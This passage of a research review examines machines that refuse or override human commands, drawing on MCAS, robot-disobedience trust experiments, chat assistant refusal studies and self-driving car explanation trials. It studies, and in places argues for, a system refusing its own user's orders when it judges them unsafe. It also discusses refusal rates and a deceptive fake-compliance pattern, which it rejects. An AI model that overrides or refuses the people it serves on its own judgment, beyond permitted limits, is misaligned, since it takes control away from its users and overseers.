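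The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and switched it off, but then couldn't control the aircraft well enough. A passenger could face a similar problem after switching off a self-driving car halfway through a swerve. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it activates only if two sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never pushes the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the control column. The last change matters most here because pilots can now overrule MCAS by pulling back on the column, which they would do anyway.

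### Why drivers might cope worse

The Qantas captain had almost 13,600 flying hours and had passed a proficiency check ten weeks before the accident, whereas most drivers have passed a single test, often decades ago. A bulletin like the one from Airbus would probably help them much less, judging by how little the car manual did to correct drivers in the lane-keeping trial. Car companies would do better to make the obvious response work, as Boeing eventually did, than to rely on people remembering a procedure.

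Drivers also have less time and less help than pilots. The Qantas captain's stick had no effect for about two seconds, during which his aircraft fell about 150 feet and still had nearly 37,000 feet below it. A car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in that time and can easily leave its lane. After the dives, the captain could concentrate on flying while the first officer talked to air traffic control and the second officer checked on the cabin. A driver usually has to steer and work out what went wrong at the same time.

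Cars have a big advantage over airliners because they can stop. The Qantas crew had to spend almost 50 minutes in an aircraft they no longer trusted, whereas most drivers could pull over within a minute or two if the car let them. A driver might therefore recover from a false intervention more easily than a pilot, but could also give up on the system sooner, since she isn't required to use that car again the next day.

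There are also far more drivers than airline pilots. The Qantas accident was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, or about 100 billion hours at an average of 30 mph. If their cars wrongly overrode them once every 28 million hours, it would happen about 3,600 times a year. One accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even cars as reliable as those airliners could give thousands of people a year good reason to distrust them.

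## Robots that refuse an order for a good reason

The Qantas captain lost trust in his aircraft because it had overridden him by mistake. People might trust a machine more if it refuses a command and turns out to be right, or they might resent it anyway. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with robots, which can refuse an order completely.

Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, call it "constructive disobedience" when a machine disobeys to follow a higher rule or to serve what the person really wants. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that AI teammates need a similar ability, which it calls intelligent disobedience.

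### Wrong orders and missing facts

Sometimes a machine should refuse an order because the order is morally wrong, for instance if someone tells a robot to hurt a person. The person giving such an order may know what they are asking for. In other cases, the person wouldn't have given the order if they had known a fact that the machine has. Briggs and Wasylyshyn call this epistemic misalignment.

On the road, the usual reason to refuse an order is that the driver is missing facts. The woman changing lanes wouldn't do so if she had seen the motorcyclist. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz imagine a man who is late for a meeting and reading his notes in a self-driving car that has slowed down because of black ice. He tells it to go faster, and it obeys and crashes. Speeding is the main exception, because drivers may know they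 are exceeding the limit.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, list five things a robot should check before accepting an order: whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is obliged by its role to obey this person, and would break a norm by doing it. A fact the driver doesn't know can change several of these answers. Going faster is fine on a dry road but reckless on ice, so a driver who doesn't know about the ice could agree with every rule in the car's software and still give an order that the car should refuse.

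Disagreements over facts should be easier to settle than disagreements over values, because one side can supply the missing fact. Briggs and Scheutz programmed a small humanoid robot to stop at the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it replied that there was no support ahead. The person promised to catch it, and it stepped off the table into their arms. But the robot couldn't check the promise, so anyone could have made it fall with a false one. A car would have the same problem if a driver said she was swerving to avoid a ladder. It couldn't prevent much if it accepted whatever she said, but rejecting everything would mean ignoring what she has seen.

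### Two robots and an emergency exit

Briggs and Wasylyshyn used a vignette study about two warehouse robots to test whether people trust a robot more or less for refusing an order when it is right. They recruited 60 unpaid volunteers from two US Navy research centres and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks.

In the story, a remote worker gave the robots identical orders to see whether they behaved differently. Both robots put a pallet in an empty part of the warehouse. The worker then told each to put another pallet in a spot in front of an emergency exit. One robot replied "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other apologised, refused, and said that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations.

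Participants rated both robots on three established trust questionnaires and also said how trustworthy each one was. They could reread the story at any time.

| Measure | Scale | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| How often trust-related descriptions fit it | 11 steps, from 0% to 100% of the time | 8.63 | 9.63 |
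| "Trustworthy" (single question) | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

The refusing robot scored significantly higher on every measure. The biggest difference was in willingness to rely on the robot, although even the refusing one scored only slightly above the middle of that scale. Participants wanted a good way to monitor the robot's decisions about equally in both cases. They apparently thought the refusing robot had better judgement, but not that it could be left unsupervised.

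The obedient robot scored better on some individual questions. Participants expected the refusing robot to perform exactly as instructed about 22 percentage points less often and to follow directions 18 points less often, which is unsurprising because it had just disobeyed an order. They also rated it about 8 points less predictable. This gap is small compared with how much the answers varied, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.16. However, Briggs and Wasylyshyn found a similar gap in an earlier study, so it may well be real.

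If this effect is real, it would be hard to eliminate in a car. When a car refuses a command because of something the driver doesn't know, the refusal nearly always surprises her, since she wouldn't have tried to change lanes if she had known about the motorcycle. A manufacturer can still make the general policy predictable, so that she knows what kinds of command the car refuses and whether she can insist.

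The experiment doesn't show that the refusal itself caused the extra trust. The refusing robot gave a reason, while the obedient one said only "Okay". The refusing robot's largest advantages were on questions about communication. For example, participants expected it to provide appropriate information about 42 percentage points more often than the obedient robot. A robot that refused silently might have scored much worse, and an obedient robot that mentioned the exit before blocking it might have scored better.

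The study also compared two robots instead of measuring how trust in one robot changed. The difference in scores may have arisen because the obedient robot lost trust by blocking the exit, even if the refusing one gained little or none. Briggs and Wasylyshyn acknowledge this limitation and expect constructive disobedience to also maintain or improve trust over time.

### Protesting robots and disobedient nurses

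Researchers had already studied people's reactions to disobedient robots for over a decade, but mostly in moral conflicts. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), Briggs and Scheutz had students order a small humanoid robot to knock down three towers of drink cans. Before the task, the robot appeared to finish building the red tower and said it was very proud of it. For half of the first 20 students, the robot obeyed every order. For the other half, it protested when told to knock down the red tower. At the first order it said it had just built the tower, at the second it said it had worked hard on it, and at the third it knelt and made sobbing noises. If the student insisted a fourth time, it obeyed.

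All ten students with the obedient robot knocked down the red tower, but only six of the ten with the protesting robot did. The difference is significant on the one-sided test that Briggs and Scheutz used (p = 0.043) but wouldn't be on a two-sided one. But two follow-ups support the finding. The robot protested to 13 more students, and eight spared the tower. With another 14, a second robot protested on behalf of the robot that had built the tower, and seven students spared it. According to Briggs and colleagues, later experiments found the same effect with a robot that didn't look human and with protests in text.

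The students rated the protesting robot as less cooperative than the obedient one (6.1 against 8.7 out of 9) but thought it understood more (7.9 against 4.1). Participants in the warehouse study similarly rated the disobedient robot as more competent but worse at following directions. Students who insisted on knocking down the tower found the robot more annoying than did those who gave in, though few were very annoyed. Briggs and Scheutz suggest that these students thought the robot was obliged to obey.

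The students lost very little by sparing the tower, because they had to knock down only one, though they were encouraged to knock down more. Stampf's drivers, who were trying to reach a bakery before it closed, had more to lose and nearly always ignored the car's objection to speeding. The robot also appealed to its supposed feelings and didn't point out any fact the students had missed. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a machine's protest can change what people do than that protesting makes people trust the machine.

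In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues asked people to judge human and robot nurses whom a doctor had ordered to forcibly medicate an unwilling patient. The medicine would help, but wasn't absolutely necessary. Across four experiments with about 2,000 participants, people generally approved more of nurses who disobeyed. They judged human and robot nurses about equally when the nurse respected the patient's wishes, but judged the robot more harshly when it used force.

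This finding may not apply to a car that refuses orders. The robot nurse disobeyed the doctor to avoid overriding the patient, and a passenger is in some ways more like the patient. A car that refuses her command overrides the person it is meant to look after, for her own good, which is what participants disliked most when a robot did it. The comparison is imperfect because a dangerous lane change also threatens the motorcyclist, while the patient was risking only his or her own health. It fits best when only the passenger is at risk.

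Laakasuo and colleagues measured moral approval, whereas Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips studied trust, using moral dilemmas in which any choice a robot makes breaks some norm. According to Briggs and Wasylyshyn's summary of Malle and Phillips's 2023 paper, people's trust depended on whether the robot's decision matched their own moral view. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, a later version of this work with 3,596 participants in three experiments, reports that a justification can restore trust even among people who think the robot chose wrongly. They blame it for that decision but still regard it as generally competent to make decisions. A driver who disagrees with her car about speeding might do the same if she accepts that the car has a reasonable rule.

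### When the robot refuses you

The people in the warehouse study judged a robot's refusal of someone else's order. They lost nothing when it refused, and they knew from the story that the pallet would block an exit. A passenger whose car won't change lanes has given the order herself, may miss her turnoff, and may not know whether anything is beside the car. Maurer's guardian-angel game suggests that it matters whose command is overridden, since players were often more willing to override another driver than to let a car override them.

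*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how people react when a robot correctly refuses their order. In the study, 38 people played a computer game for about 20 minutes, searching a burning building with a robot teammate. The player could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire, but it didn't come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone leave the building, which the player couldn't see. The robot told half the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first.

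The game regularly asked players how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Right after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It had to help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by more than three points in both groups, even though the robot was doing the right thing and half of the players knew its reason. Knowing the reason seems to have helped only later. By the end, the players who had heard it trusted the robot about as much as they had before the drop, while the others had recovered only about half of the trust they had lost. This difference between the groups is significant (p = 0.026).

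The explanation gets less support from a longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points in the group without a reason and by 5.8 in the group with one. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size, so this is poor evidence that the groups differed.

The sudden fall in trust may also be partly due to when trust was measured. Someone whose teammate has just declined to help with a fire could give a low trust score because they are annoyed, or because the teammate isn't there. Webb and colleagues suggest that people's first emotional response may be separate from their later judgement. A temporary loss of trust still matters in a car, because a passenger could easily do something rash in those first seconds, such as grabbing the wheel.

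Unlike most orders that a car refuses on the road, the player's order in the game was sensible, and the robot refused it only because it had something more urgent to do for someone else. A woman whose car keeps her away from a motorcycle benefits from the refusal herself, and she can see the motorcycle when it passes, so her trust might fall less and recover faster than a player's. The man on black ice would be more like the players, because if the car slows down and nothing happens, he has only the car's explanation as evidence that the road was dangerous.

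Giving people a reason may also matter less than letting them insist. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) found that people trusted a robot more when they had more control during a conflict with it. The robot's explanations had no significant effect. Webb's players couldn't make the robot come, so they had little except its message to judge it by.

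### When the refusal is wrong

Every refusal in these trust experiments had a good reason. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that a robot which sometimes refuses safe orders, or misses real hazards, could end up less trusted than one that always obeys. The advantage they found might therefore be a "precarious peak", where such mistakes would cause trust to fall sharply.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a refusal that looks right to the person raises trust by $g$, one that looks wrong lowers it by $l$, and a share $p$ of refusals look right. On average, refusals increase trust only if

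$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a wrong refusal reduces trust four times as much as a right one raises it, more than 80% of refusals have to look right for trust to grow overall. The factor of four is illustrative, but losses probably outweigh gains. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues in which trust rose gradually while a robot worked properly and fell by more each time it made a mistake. In the earlier drunk-driving example, only a third of the car's refusals were right, which is far below 80%.

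How the refusal looks to the passenger also matters in this model, and she often can't tell whether it was right. If 95% of a car's refusals are right but she can confirm only half of those, she will know the car was right in fewer than half of all its refusals. She may assume the rest were right too, especially early on. After she catches a mistake, she will probably be less generous, and correct refusals that she can't confirm could start to count against the car.

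Repeated mistakes also seem hard to make up for. Wadley (2023), in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, describes a study in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully repaired trust after a robot had made three mistakes. A record of mistakes may also make people less receptive to refusals made for a good reason. In one of the nursing experiments, Laakasuo and colleagues described some nurses as constantly making mistakes. This reduced approval of the nurses' actions, particularly when they disobeyed the doctor. Participants even preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow the order and use force, but they didn't prefer this for an incompetent robot.

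Missed hazards could be just as damaging as false refusals. A driver whose car always obeys knows she has to check the blind spot herself, but one whose car has refused several dangerous lane changes may start to treat its compliance as a sign that the lane is clear, much as drivers of lane-centring cars credited them with abilities they didn't have. When the car then carries out a command it should have refused, she is more likely to crash and has more reason to feel let down.

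Briggs and Wasylyshyn were collecting data on imperfect disobedience in 2025, but they don't appear to have published any by early December 2026. Their 2026 paper, *Beyond Justification*, is instead about whether a robot seems more trustworthy if it adds something constructive to the reason for its refusal.

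## How the wording of a refusal changes the reaction

The robot in the warehouse story apologised and cited a safety regulation when it refused an order. People might have rated it quite differently if it had refused the same order with a curt "no", a scolding, or an offer to put the pallet somewhere else. This matters to carmakers because changing what a car's voice says is much cheaper than changing how often the car has to refuse.

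Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car starts to feel sick on a motorway and tells the car to stop. This stretch has no hard shoulder, and a lorry is close behind. The car keeps going, and she hears one of four replies:

- A bare refusal: "Unable to stop here."
- A rule: "Stopping on a motorway isn't allowed."
- A hazard: "There's no hard shoulder here, and a lorry is close behind."
- A hazard with an alternative: "There's no hard shoulder here, and a lorry is close behind. The next services are two minutes away. Stop there?"

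The car drives the same way for the next two minutes whichever reply she hears, so any difference in her reaction comes from the words. The evidence on such differences comes mainly from studies of robots and chat assistants. In most of these experiments, people rated or chose between prepared replies, often ones that answered someone else's request. Their preferences may not hold for a passenger who urgently needs to get out.

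### How a refusal can slight the person who asked

In politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1987, "face" is the public image people want to maintain. It includes negative face, the claim to act freely and not be imposed on, and positive face, the wish for others to approve of who one is and what one wants. Anything that damages either is a face threat, and its size depends on the difference in power between the two sides, how well they know each other, and how much is at stake. An order threatens the recipient's negative face, while refusing it on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave it, because the refusal expresses disapproval of what they wanted.

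A car that refuses to stop prevents the passenger from doing what she wants, which sets off reactance, and it may imply that she was foolish to ask. Rewording the refusal can remove most of the implied criticism, but it can't do much about her loss of control unless it gives her some choice back.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a robot's refusal should threaten a person's face, or public self-image, in proportion to how bad the request was. They showed 58 people videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaches two students to play Battleship. After one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either for a hint about how to win, a minor offence, or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet, a serious one. The robot either asks whether the student should really be making this request or gives a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't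 ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Everyone watched all four combinations of request and reply.

Participants rated the harshness of each reply from 0 to 100, where 50 was ideal. They found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint. The Bayes factor was about 89,000, meaning the ratings were about 89,000 times more likely if the reply missed the ideal than if it matched it. The evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet was weak, with a Bayes factor of only 2.7. Of the four combinations, only rebuking the student for wanting a hint made the robot clearly less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that it is safer for a robot to be too gentle than too harsh.

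The rebuke also failed to change people's moral judgments. How wrong they thought the request was, and whether they thought it would have been acceptable for the robot to comply, depended only on the request.

A passenger who feels sick has done nothing wrong, so by this principle the car's reply should contain almost no reproach. The same usually applies when a car refuses a command because the person is missing a fact. A rebuke might be proportionate if a drunk owner demanded to drive, though even then it might only start an argument.

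An apology doesn't necessarily soften a refusal. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots refusing unsafe requests tend to apologise first and then raise the moral stakes. A car could do the same by saying "Sorry, but stopping here would put other people's lives at risk", which starts politely but then suggests that the passenger is selfish.

A gentle refusal also has to be recognisable as a refusal. If the car asked "Are you sure you want to stop here?", the passenger would probably say yes and expect it to stop. Briggs and colleagues warn that a robot that asks for clarification of an improper order, instead of rejecting it outright, can be a bad influence on the person who gave the order and on bystanders. The question in the Battleship videos avoided this problem because it clearly expressed disapproval.

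### Refusing without a reason

"Unable to stop here" doesn't reproach the passenger, but it is ambiguous, and she might think the brakes have failed. A person who refuses on principle is able to act but unwilling. Jackson and colleagues point out that this distinction blurs in a robot, whose programming may make it unable to act wrongly. The distinction still matters a great deal to the passenger, because being in a car that can't stop is an emergency, whereas a refusal to stop at one spot is a nuisance.

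Experiments on chat assistants suggest that people dislike bare refusals even when they are in no danger. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, one on requests that an assistant couldn't fulfil for technical reasons and one on requests that its policies ruled out. The studies compared brief denials with three fuller styles. People found the brief denials significantly more frustrating, and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant.

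Giving a reason for a refusal may help only if refusals are rare. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each saw an assistant respond to 18 factual questions, with some true answers and some false ones. The assistant never refused in one group, refused twice in others, and refused four times in the rest. When it refused, it gave no reason, said it had found too little information, or said it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

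| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction with a bare refusal | Satisfaction with an explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason made a significant difference when the assistant refused twice, but not when it refused four times (p = 0.11). People may lose patience with explanations from a system that often fails them. They may also have tired of the wording, because those who saw four explained refusals read the same two reasons twice each. If so, a car that named a different hazard each time would do better than one that repeated the same reasons. Refusals without a reason scored so close to the bottom of the scale that the study couldn't have shown much further damage from repeating them.

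Even the best refusals scored lower than false answers, although participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than true ones. The refusals also didn't make the assistant's other answers seem more accurate, so participants apparently didn't take them as a sign of caution. Participants were rating replies to questions chosen by the researchers, and a false answer had no consequences for them. Still, the result is a reason not to design refusals to maximise satisfaction, because a car might score best on that measure by obeying a dangerous command, such as stopping in front of a lorry.

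The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that AI models sometimes refused political requests very briefly and without explanation, and at other times cited legal, policy or safety grounds. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, thinks such differences could confuse users. A passenger who used several makes of robotaxi could be confused in the same way, and might mistake a curt refusal for a fault if the previous car had given a reason.

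### Giving a rule as the reason

A machine with more than one reason to refuse an order has to choose which to mention. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied orders that were both wrong and difficult. In their videos, somebody tells Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person called Gabbie. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which makes nine versions of the order. The researchers told participants beforehand that pushing was somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing was nearly impossible.

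Each of the 97 participants watched three of the nine orders. After each one, they picked the reply they preferred from four options.

| Reason in the robot's reply | Pushing (10% chance of failure) | Dropping (50%) | Throwing (100%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("I cannot do that") | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| It would be wrong | 47 | 40 | 45 | 132 |
| It would probably fail | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
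| Both | 37 | 47 | 42 | 126 |

In 89% of the 291 choices, people wanted the robot to mention that the order was wrong. They were split on whether it should also mention its limited ability, and the difficulty of the order did not affect this split. Even when the robot was certain to fail, just under half wanted it to say so. Slightly more people chose no reason than chose inability alone, perhaps because a robot that refuses to throw hot coffee at someone only because it would miss seems willing to throw it.

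Some participants commented that talking about the robot's abilities weakened the moral point. Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or thought that people would stop asking if they knew it couldn't obey.

Hanson and colleagues recommend that robots always include the moral reason and add the practical one selectively. This advice is hard to apply to a car. The participants already knew what the robot could do, so they learned nothing new from the practical reason, but a passenger may not know how much room her car needs to stop. The participants also thought every order was wrong to some extent, even the one to push an empty cup onto Gabbie. The chat assistants also gave reasons about their own limits, but those reasons made rare refusals more acceptable, presumably because nothing more important was left out. People seem to object to a practical reason mostly when it replaces a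 moral one.

The moral replies also mentioned both harm and wrongness, which the car would have to choose between. For the hot coffee, the robot said that obeying would harm Gabbie and that this would be really wrong. The experiment can't show which of the two people liked hearing about, so it only weakly supports "Stopping on a motorway isn't allowed", which mentions a rule but no harm.

A robot can also justify a refusal by its role instead of a rule. In Wen, Jackson and colleagues' *Towards A Role Ethics Approach to Command Rejection*, a robot instructor turned down a request that amounted to cheating. It either named the rule ("cheating is wrong") or appealed to its role ("A good instructor wouldn't do that"). It phrased each reason as a question, a refusal or a rebuke, and 128 Americans each saw one of the six versions. Both kinds of reason raised trust in the robot about equally. The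 rule increased mindfulness, a measure of how attentive and reflective people felt, more than the role did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the rule may have caused stronger feelings, and describe the results as preliminary.

Stronger feelings would not help the sick passenger. "A careful driver wouldn't stop here" might also insult the driver more than citing the rule would, since it implies that her judgement is worse than the car's. The rule's one real advantage is that it applies to every motorway, so she would know what to expect next time. But she may well object that motorway rules usually make exceptions for emergencies and that this is one.

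### Naming the hazard

A refusal worded as "There's no hard shoulder here, and a lorry is close behind" gives the reason without suggesting that the passenger has done anything wrong. She only has to accept that she was missing some facts, which she can check by looking out of the window.

A refusal that states a fact also gives the passenger much more to reply to than a bare refusal or a rule. To show this, Briggs and colleagues rewrote part of "Runaround", a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov in which two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium. In one version, the robot refuses because charts show volcanic activity in that sector, and the engineer lists other sectors where it can find the mineral. In another, the robot refuses because caustic vapours could damage it. The engineer replies that he and his colleague may die without the selenium, and the robot goes. Briggs and colleagues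 regard a refusal as the usual starting point for sorting out a misunderstanding. If the car tells the passenger it won't stop because there is no hard shoulder, she can ask it to stop where the shoulder begins again, or explain that she has chest pains and isn't just carsick.

The best evidence that giving a factual reason helps comes from Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, in which a robot refused the player's own request. Trust recovered better among players who heard why. Those players also rated the robot higher for integrity and for acting as part of the team after the game than before it, while the other players' ratings on both fell.

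This suggests that the reason mattered most for how people judged the robot's intentions. A passenger who hears only "Unable to stop here" may wonder whose interests the car is serving, for instance whether the taxi company wants to avoid a delay. Mentioning the lorry rules that out. Even so, the wording probably won't help much in the first few seconds, because giving a reason didn't prevent the players' initial loss of trust.

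The two messages in the game also differed in what they implied about timing. When the robot gave its reason, it said that it couldn't come "right now" and had to help someone evacuate "first", which implied that it would come later. The other players heard only "I'm busy", which didn't indicate when they would get help. Some of the better recovery may therefore have come from the implied promise rather than the reason. A third group that heard "I'm busy, but I'll be there in 30 seconds" could have helped separate the two effects. The sick passenger might also prefer a message like that, because she cares more about how soon the car will stop than why it hasn't.

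### Offering somewhere else to stop

The fourth reply includes both, along with a request for her agreement, which gives her back a little of the control that the refusal took away. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) cautiously conclude that refusals with "constructive elaborations" may make a robot seem more trustworthy. In the warehouse, for example, the robot could have suggested another spot for the pallet.

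Experiments with chat assistants support the same conclusion. Wester and colleagues found that people generally appreciated refusals that diverted them to something else. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper on assistants that refuse to help creative writers, uses the same refusal styles. Its diverting refusals suggest three activities to do instead of using AI and name the benefits of each. The researchers added the benefits because participants wanted more than to be told what to do. One participant also wanted "a reasonable reason" for a refusal, so an alternative probably works better alongside a reason than in place of one.

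It matters, though, how close the alternative is to the original request. A writer who wanted a plot may not be pleased to be told to go for a walk. Offering to stop at the services is better because it gives the passenger what she asked for, only two minutes later. If the next exit were 20 minutes away, the same sentence would be accurate but almost useless, and the car would need to find a nearer place to stop, such as an emergency bay.

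*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 responses from an AI assistant to requests that could be harmless or harmful, such as one for classic jokes. Each person played someone with an assigned motive, such as wanting the jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting to offend somebody. The assistant complied, refused bluntly, refused with a reason, offered related information, or partially complied by giving general information that nobody could act on. People reacted best to full compliance, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance came second and cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a blunt refusal. How well the response matched people's expectations affected their reactions most, while the assigned motive had little effect.

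A car shouldn't copy partial compliance literally. Zheng and colleagues describe it as deliberately vague, with no sign that the assistant is refusing. The equivalent in a car would be to answer "Looking for a place to stop" and then drive on without looking. Briggs and colleagues warn against appearing to accept an order and never carrying it out, because this is deceptive and people may lose trust in the robot when they find out. The passenger would find out within a minute or two and would have less reason to believe the car's next message.

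An honest version is possible because a car can do part of what the passenger wants. It could move to the slow lane straight away, start indicating for the exit and count down the distance on a display. She would then see that her command had some effect. The chat experiments can't show how much this would help, because their participants reacted only to text.

### When the passenger asks again

The driver may ignore the car's offer and repeat her command. The car could then repeat itself, plead with her or become more forceful. Researchers studied a similar choice in virtual reality with 57 people, most of them psychology students. Each person was sorting dishes in a kitchen under time pressure when a robot about as tall as an adult came in to clean the floor where they stood. The robot made a polite appeal, pointed out the benefit of a clean kitchen, or gave a command. If the person hadn't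 moved after ten seconds, it tried one of the other approaches. A control group heard only that the robot would like to continue cleaning there.

On the first encounter, people found the robot less acceptable, polite and trustworthy if it opened with a command and then softened than if it opened with an appeal or a benefit. These differences were no longer significant on the second encounter. One woman said she had meant to step aside at once, but the unfriendly command irritated her, and she moved only when the robot asked more nicely. This looks like a small case of reactance. The control group also rated the robot highly acceptable on the first encounter, which suggests that a plain statement without persuasion can be polite enough.

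The wording had no significant effect on whether people moved. Generally between 40% and 60% did, and only 6% gave the robot's manner as their reason. Most thought their own task was more important than the robot's. With about eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. But the result fits the behaviour of Stampf's drivers, who kept speeding towards the bakery almost regardless of which of the eleven objections they heard. The main evidence against this comes from the students who spared the robot's tower, but they had little to lose by giving in.

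Politeness may therefore improve people's opinion of a machine more than their willingness to go along with it. The robot in the kitchen also needed people to move, whereas the car on the motorway can carry on without the passenger's cooperation. The most important thing is that she doesn't try to open the door or grab the wheel, and none of these experiments measured that kind of reaction. A passenger who is about to be sick will probably pay more attention to being told "two minutes" than to how politely the car says it.

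## Cars that explain their actions

Researchers have tested cars that explain their actions for more than a decade, so carmakers don't have to rely only on evidence from robots and chat assistants. In most of these studies, though, the car explains an automatic action, such as braking for an obstacle, that doesn't conflict with any command from the driver. Explaining why the car isn't doing what the driver wants is probably harder.

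An explanation might raise people's trust in the car. It might also make their trust more accurate, so that they go along with the car when it is right and resist when it is wrong. Or it might just make an override easier to put up with. Most studies measure whether trust goes up, which is a poor measure of success by itself because a persuasive explanation could raise trust even in a car with bad sensors.

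### What the car is doing, or why

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 university students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The car braked by itself when something like debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing. This setup is closer to an override than those in most experiments on explanations, because the students were driving when the car braked.

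Students who heard about the obstacle, whether or not they were also told that the car was braking, accepted the car more. Their ratings of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed added up to 24.3 on average, apparently out of 40, against 21.4 for the other students. Koo and colleagues treat a higher score as greater trust, but "dominant" is an odd trait to include, because a driver who felt bullied by the car could have rated it highly on that.

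According to the paper, the combined message left students feeling the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, and "Obstacle ahead" left them feeling best. This result is hard to rely on because the published figures are inconsistent. Koo and colleagues say higher scores mean better feelings, yet they report a higher score for the group that supposedly felt worst (15.6 against 11.8). They may have printed the scores before reversing the scale. They also report a p-value below 0.001, but their test statistic implies about 0.02.

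Only one of six measures of safe driving differed significantly between the groups, the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over it 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard the combined message. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, even though they still had to steer. "Obstacle ahead" made no difference to driving compared with silence. If these results hold up, the message drivers liked least was also the safest, and a carmaker that chose its messages by customer surveys would pick a different one.

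### Before the action or after it

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied the timing of the explanations instead. They put 32 drivers in a simulated Level 4 car, which did all the driving once they switched on the automation. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive, such as a police car coming up behind or a change of route. On one drive the car explained nothing. On another it explained each action seven seconds before acting, and on another within a second after. On the remaining drive it asked for approval, for example "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?", and didn't act if the driver said no.

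Drivers gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained its actions in advance, which scored significantly higher than the silent car (p = 0.013) and the car that explained its actions afterwards (p = 0.018). But when Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for the advance and after-the-fact explanations, the average didn't differ significantly from the silent car's rating (p = 0.48). Explanations also had no significant effect on anxiety or mental workload.

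Letting drivers refuse the car's proposed action helped less than the researchers had expected. Drivers trusted the car that asked for approval less than the one that explained its action and went ahead (p = 0.04), liked it less (p = 0.031) and thought it less intelligent (p = 0.041). Du and colleagues suggest that a car which asks may seem unable to decide for itself. The questions it asked probably added to that impression. "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" implies that the car is having trouble reading the road. The car also asked whether to pull over for an emergency vehicle, which a competent driver wouldn't need to ask a passenger.

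At the end, however, the same people ranked the four cars by trust, and they placed the one that asked for approval and the one that gave advance explanations about equally, above the other two. The researchers think that people's own idea of trust may differ from the questionnaire's. The wording of the ranking question may also matter, because it described the four methods side by side and asked how much people trusted the car "based on how it provided information". Some may have ranked the methods by how considerate they sounded.

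Another weakness of the experiment is that each kind of explanation came with a largely different set of events. The drive with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the drive with advance explanations included an oversized vehicle blocking the road. The events could therefore explain some of the difference in trust.

### Why a late explanation might fail

Du and colleagues point to timing as the reason explanations didn't raise trust in a 2018 experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler. Forty drivers each experienced three takeover requests, some with more obvious causes than others. Half got an explanation afterwards. They felt they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better, but they trusted and accepted the system no more than the other drivers did. After a takeover caused by roadworks, trust fell among the drivers who got explanations and stayed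 the same among those who didn't.

| Experiment | What the car did | When it gave a reason | Effect of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Braked while the person was driving | About 1 second before | Higher acceptance |
| Du and colleagues | Slowed, changed lanes or rerouted by itself | 7 seconds before | Higher trust |
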